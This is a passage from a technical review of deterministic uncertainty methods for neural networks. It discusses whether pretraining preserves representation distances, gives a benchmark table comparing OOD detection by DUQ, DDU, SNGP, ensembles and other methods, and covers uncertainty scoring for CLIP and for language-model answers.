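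The constraint didn't make predictions more robust to noise in the images either. Accuracy fell by about 27% for the Bayesian models with or without the constraint, and by about 18% for the plain transformer. The constraint did make the uncertainty more consistent between runs and data sets. The researchers also tested adversarial changes, but they designed these against a separate ResNet rather than the header itself, so this wasn't a worst-case test of the header's smoothness. The main experiments don't include images from unknown classes, so they don't show whether the method improves OOD detection.

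### Does pretraining preserve distances?

Both SNGP with BERT and the vision header rely on pretraining for sensitivity. Pretraining plausibly provides it in BERT's case, because BERT learns by predicting words hidden from a sentence. Almost any remaining word can be a useful clue, so this training encourages the network to keep information about all of them. Training a classifier only to recognise 150 kinds of request encourages this much less.

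However, retaining information doesn't guarantee that distances stay large enough to use. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, using a loss that rewards only separating the classes. A pretrained network might therefore preserve distances at first but lose them during fine-tuning.

Schäfer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. To find wrongly labelled images, they compared each image's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the representation of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the ResNet on the noisy data made this method about 14% worse on average. This could be because fine-tuning discards useful structure, but it could also be because the network learned the wrong labels.

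The unmodified pretrained representation also worked better than the constrained header. For labels swapped between similar images, nearest neighbours in the pretrained representation detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the header's uncertainty and 0.94 for both combined. This test was difficult for nearest neighbours because the researchers had used the same representation to choose which labels to swap, so the wrong labels tended to agree with the neighbours.

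Charpentier and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improves OOD detection, which also shows that pretrained features are useful, but not that they satisfy either bound. For text, a direct test could divide the distance between two sentences' representations by people's rating of how much the sentences differ in meaning. High ratios would indicate a lack of smoothness, and low ratios a lack of sensitivity. Measuring the ratios before and after fine-tuning, with and without the constraint, would show how fine-tuning and the constraint each affect them. Liu and colleagues instead measured detection and calibration with BERT, and Schäfer and colleagues measured accuracy and uncertainty in their main experiments. Neither set of results shows how close the networks came to satisfying the bi-Lipschitz condition.

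### A current comparison

Hofman and colleagues published a more recent comparison of DUMs with other methods in 2026, as a benchmark released with the *probly* library. They trained the models themselves and averaged the results over three runs. Gillis and Trappenberg instead rate methods qualitatively in their survey, and they place DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection.

The table shows the AUROC for OOD detection. For CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 learned from scratch, with CIFAR-100 as the similar ("near") unfamiliar set and four other image collections as the "far" sets. For ImageNet, a pretrained ResNet-50 received 20 more epochs of training. The near sets contain classes that are easy to confuse with those in ImageNet, and the far sets contain textures and photographs of plants and animals:

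| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| PostNet | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
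| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU was about as good as the ensemble, while DUQ and SNGP were worse than the plain network. On ImageNet, DDU still beat the plain network on the far sets but did much worse on the near ones. These results support DDU's high rating only on fairly easy tasks, and they don't support DUQ's.

The switch to a pretrained network may have hurt SNGP and DDU. Both apply spectral normalisation to weights that pretraining had left unconstrained, and 20 epochs may not be enough for them to adapt. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of a harder task. The Laplace approximation, which was applied to an ordinary trained network and doesn't constrain the representation, did better than any DUM on ImageNet.

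Pretraining affects ensembles too. All ten members started from the same ImageNet weights, so only the randomness of further training made them differ. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks but computes a different score. It takes the lowest and highest probabilities that the members give each class and measures how much the entropy can vary within those ranges. Changing only the score raised the AUROC on all four tests, by 0.008 to 0.024.

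On ImageNet, the benchmark measures selective prediction by the average accuracy over all rejection rates, which was 0.927 for the plain network, 0.928 for DDU, 0.892 for SNGP and 0.935 for the ensemble. The benchmark uses DDU's softmax entropy for this task, so the DDU result doesn't show that density predicts errors.

The active-learning results vary even more between data sets. On CIFAR-10, DUQ had an average accuracy of 0.824 over the labelling rounds, compared with 0.815 for the best plain baseline. On a table of measurements of handwritten letters, its accuracy was only 0.202, compared with 0.934 for a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples. SNGP also failed on the letters. Hofman and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers, and DUQ's length scale of 0.1 came from image experiments, so poor settings are a likely cause. Someone who applies these methods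 to a new kind of data can't rely on the default settings.

The comparison is informative about pretrained networks and large numbers of classes, but none of the benchmark networks is a transformer, so the results may not carry over to attention-based models.

### Reading the representation of a language or vision-language model

Retraining a large pretrained model takes a lot of compute, so the least demanding approach is to keep its weights fixed and use only its representations, which requires no constraint on the network. For a language model, one can represent each prompt by a vector, such as the average of its token vectors at one layer, and fit a density like DDU's to a reference set of prompts that the system is meant to handle. The system then flags new prompts with low density.

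The score is available before the model generates any text, so a system can reject a prompt without using any computation on an answer. As with image classifiers, an earlier layer may retain more of the relevant information than the last one.

However, a language model's pretraining data are usually too large to summarise this way, and often secret, so the density describes the reference set instead. "Unfamiliar" therefore means unlike the reference set. For example, a banking chatbot may flag a question about medicine because no reference prompt resembles it, even though the underlying model can answer it well.

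Vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, allow an even simpler approach. CLIP learns to place photographs near their captions in a shared space. It can then classify a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The phrase vectors serve as class centroids, like those in DUQ, but computing them requires no training images.

The choice of score still matters. Suppose a picture of a bird has a similarity of 0.20 with the cat phrase and 0.22 with the dog phrase, while pictures of dogs typically reach 0.30 with the dog phrase. The largest similarity, 0.22, shows that the picture fits neither phrase well. But CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, which turns the difference of 0.02 into a probability of 0.88 for "dog".

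Feature collapse is still possible in such a model. Training rewards it for representing what appears in captions, so if most captions describe two similar species only as "a bird", training does little to make the model distinguish them.

### Unfamiliar prompts and false answers

A score for unfamiliar prompts shouldn't be used as a detector of false answers, because a language model can be wrong about familiar questions and right about strange ones:

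| Prompt | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The capital of France is Paris | The capital of Australia is Sydney |
| Unfamiliar | A correct reply to a question spelled backwards | An invented capital for an invented country |

The density of the prompt can separate the rows of this table but not the columns. In the top row, both questions have the same form and would probably get similar representations. The same distinction exists between OOD detection and error prediction in image classifiers.

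Gillis and Trappenberg treat uncertainty in language models as an emerging area alongside the methods they survey. Methods for finding false answers often compare several answers to the same prompt. The language-model example in *probly* uses two such methods rather than a DUM, but Hofman and colleagues present it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how these methods would compare with feature density.

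Semantic entropy uses a second language model to group the answers by meaning, then calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the entropy is 0.61. Spectral entropy uses the similarities between the answers' representations instead of strict groups. It is 0 when all the answers have the same representation and log 10, or 2.3, when ten answers are completely unrelated. It therefore relies on distances in a representation, but between the model's own answers rather than between an input and the training data.

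Both methods require several generated answers per prompt, so they lose the main advantage of a DUM. They also miss errors that the model makes consistently. If all ten answers are "Sydney", both entropies are zero or close to it.
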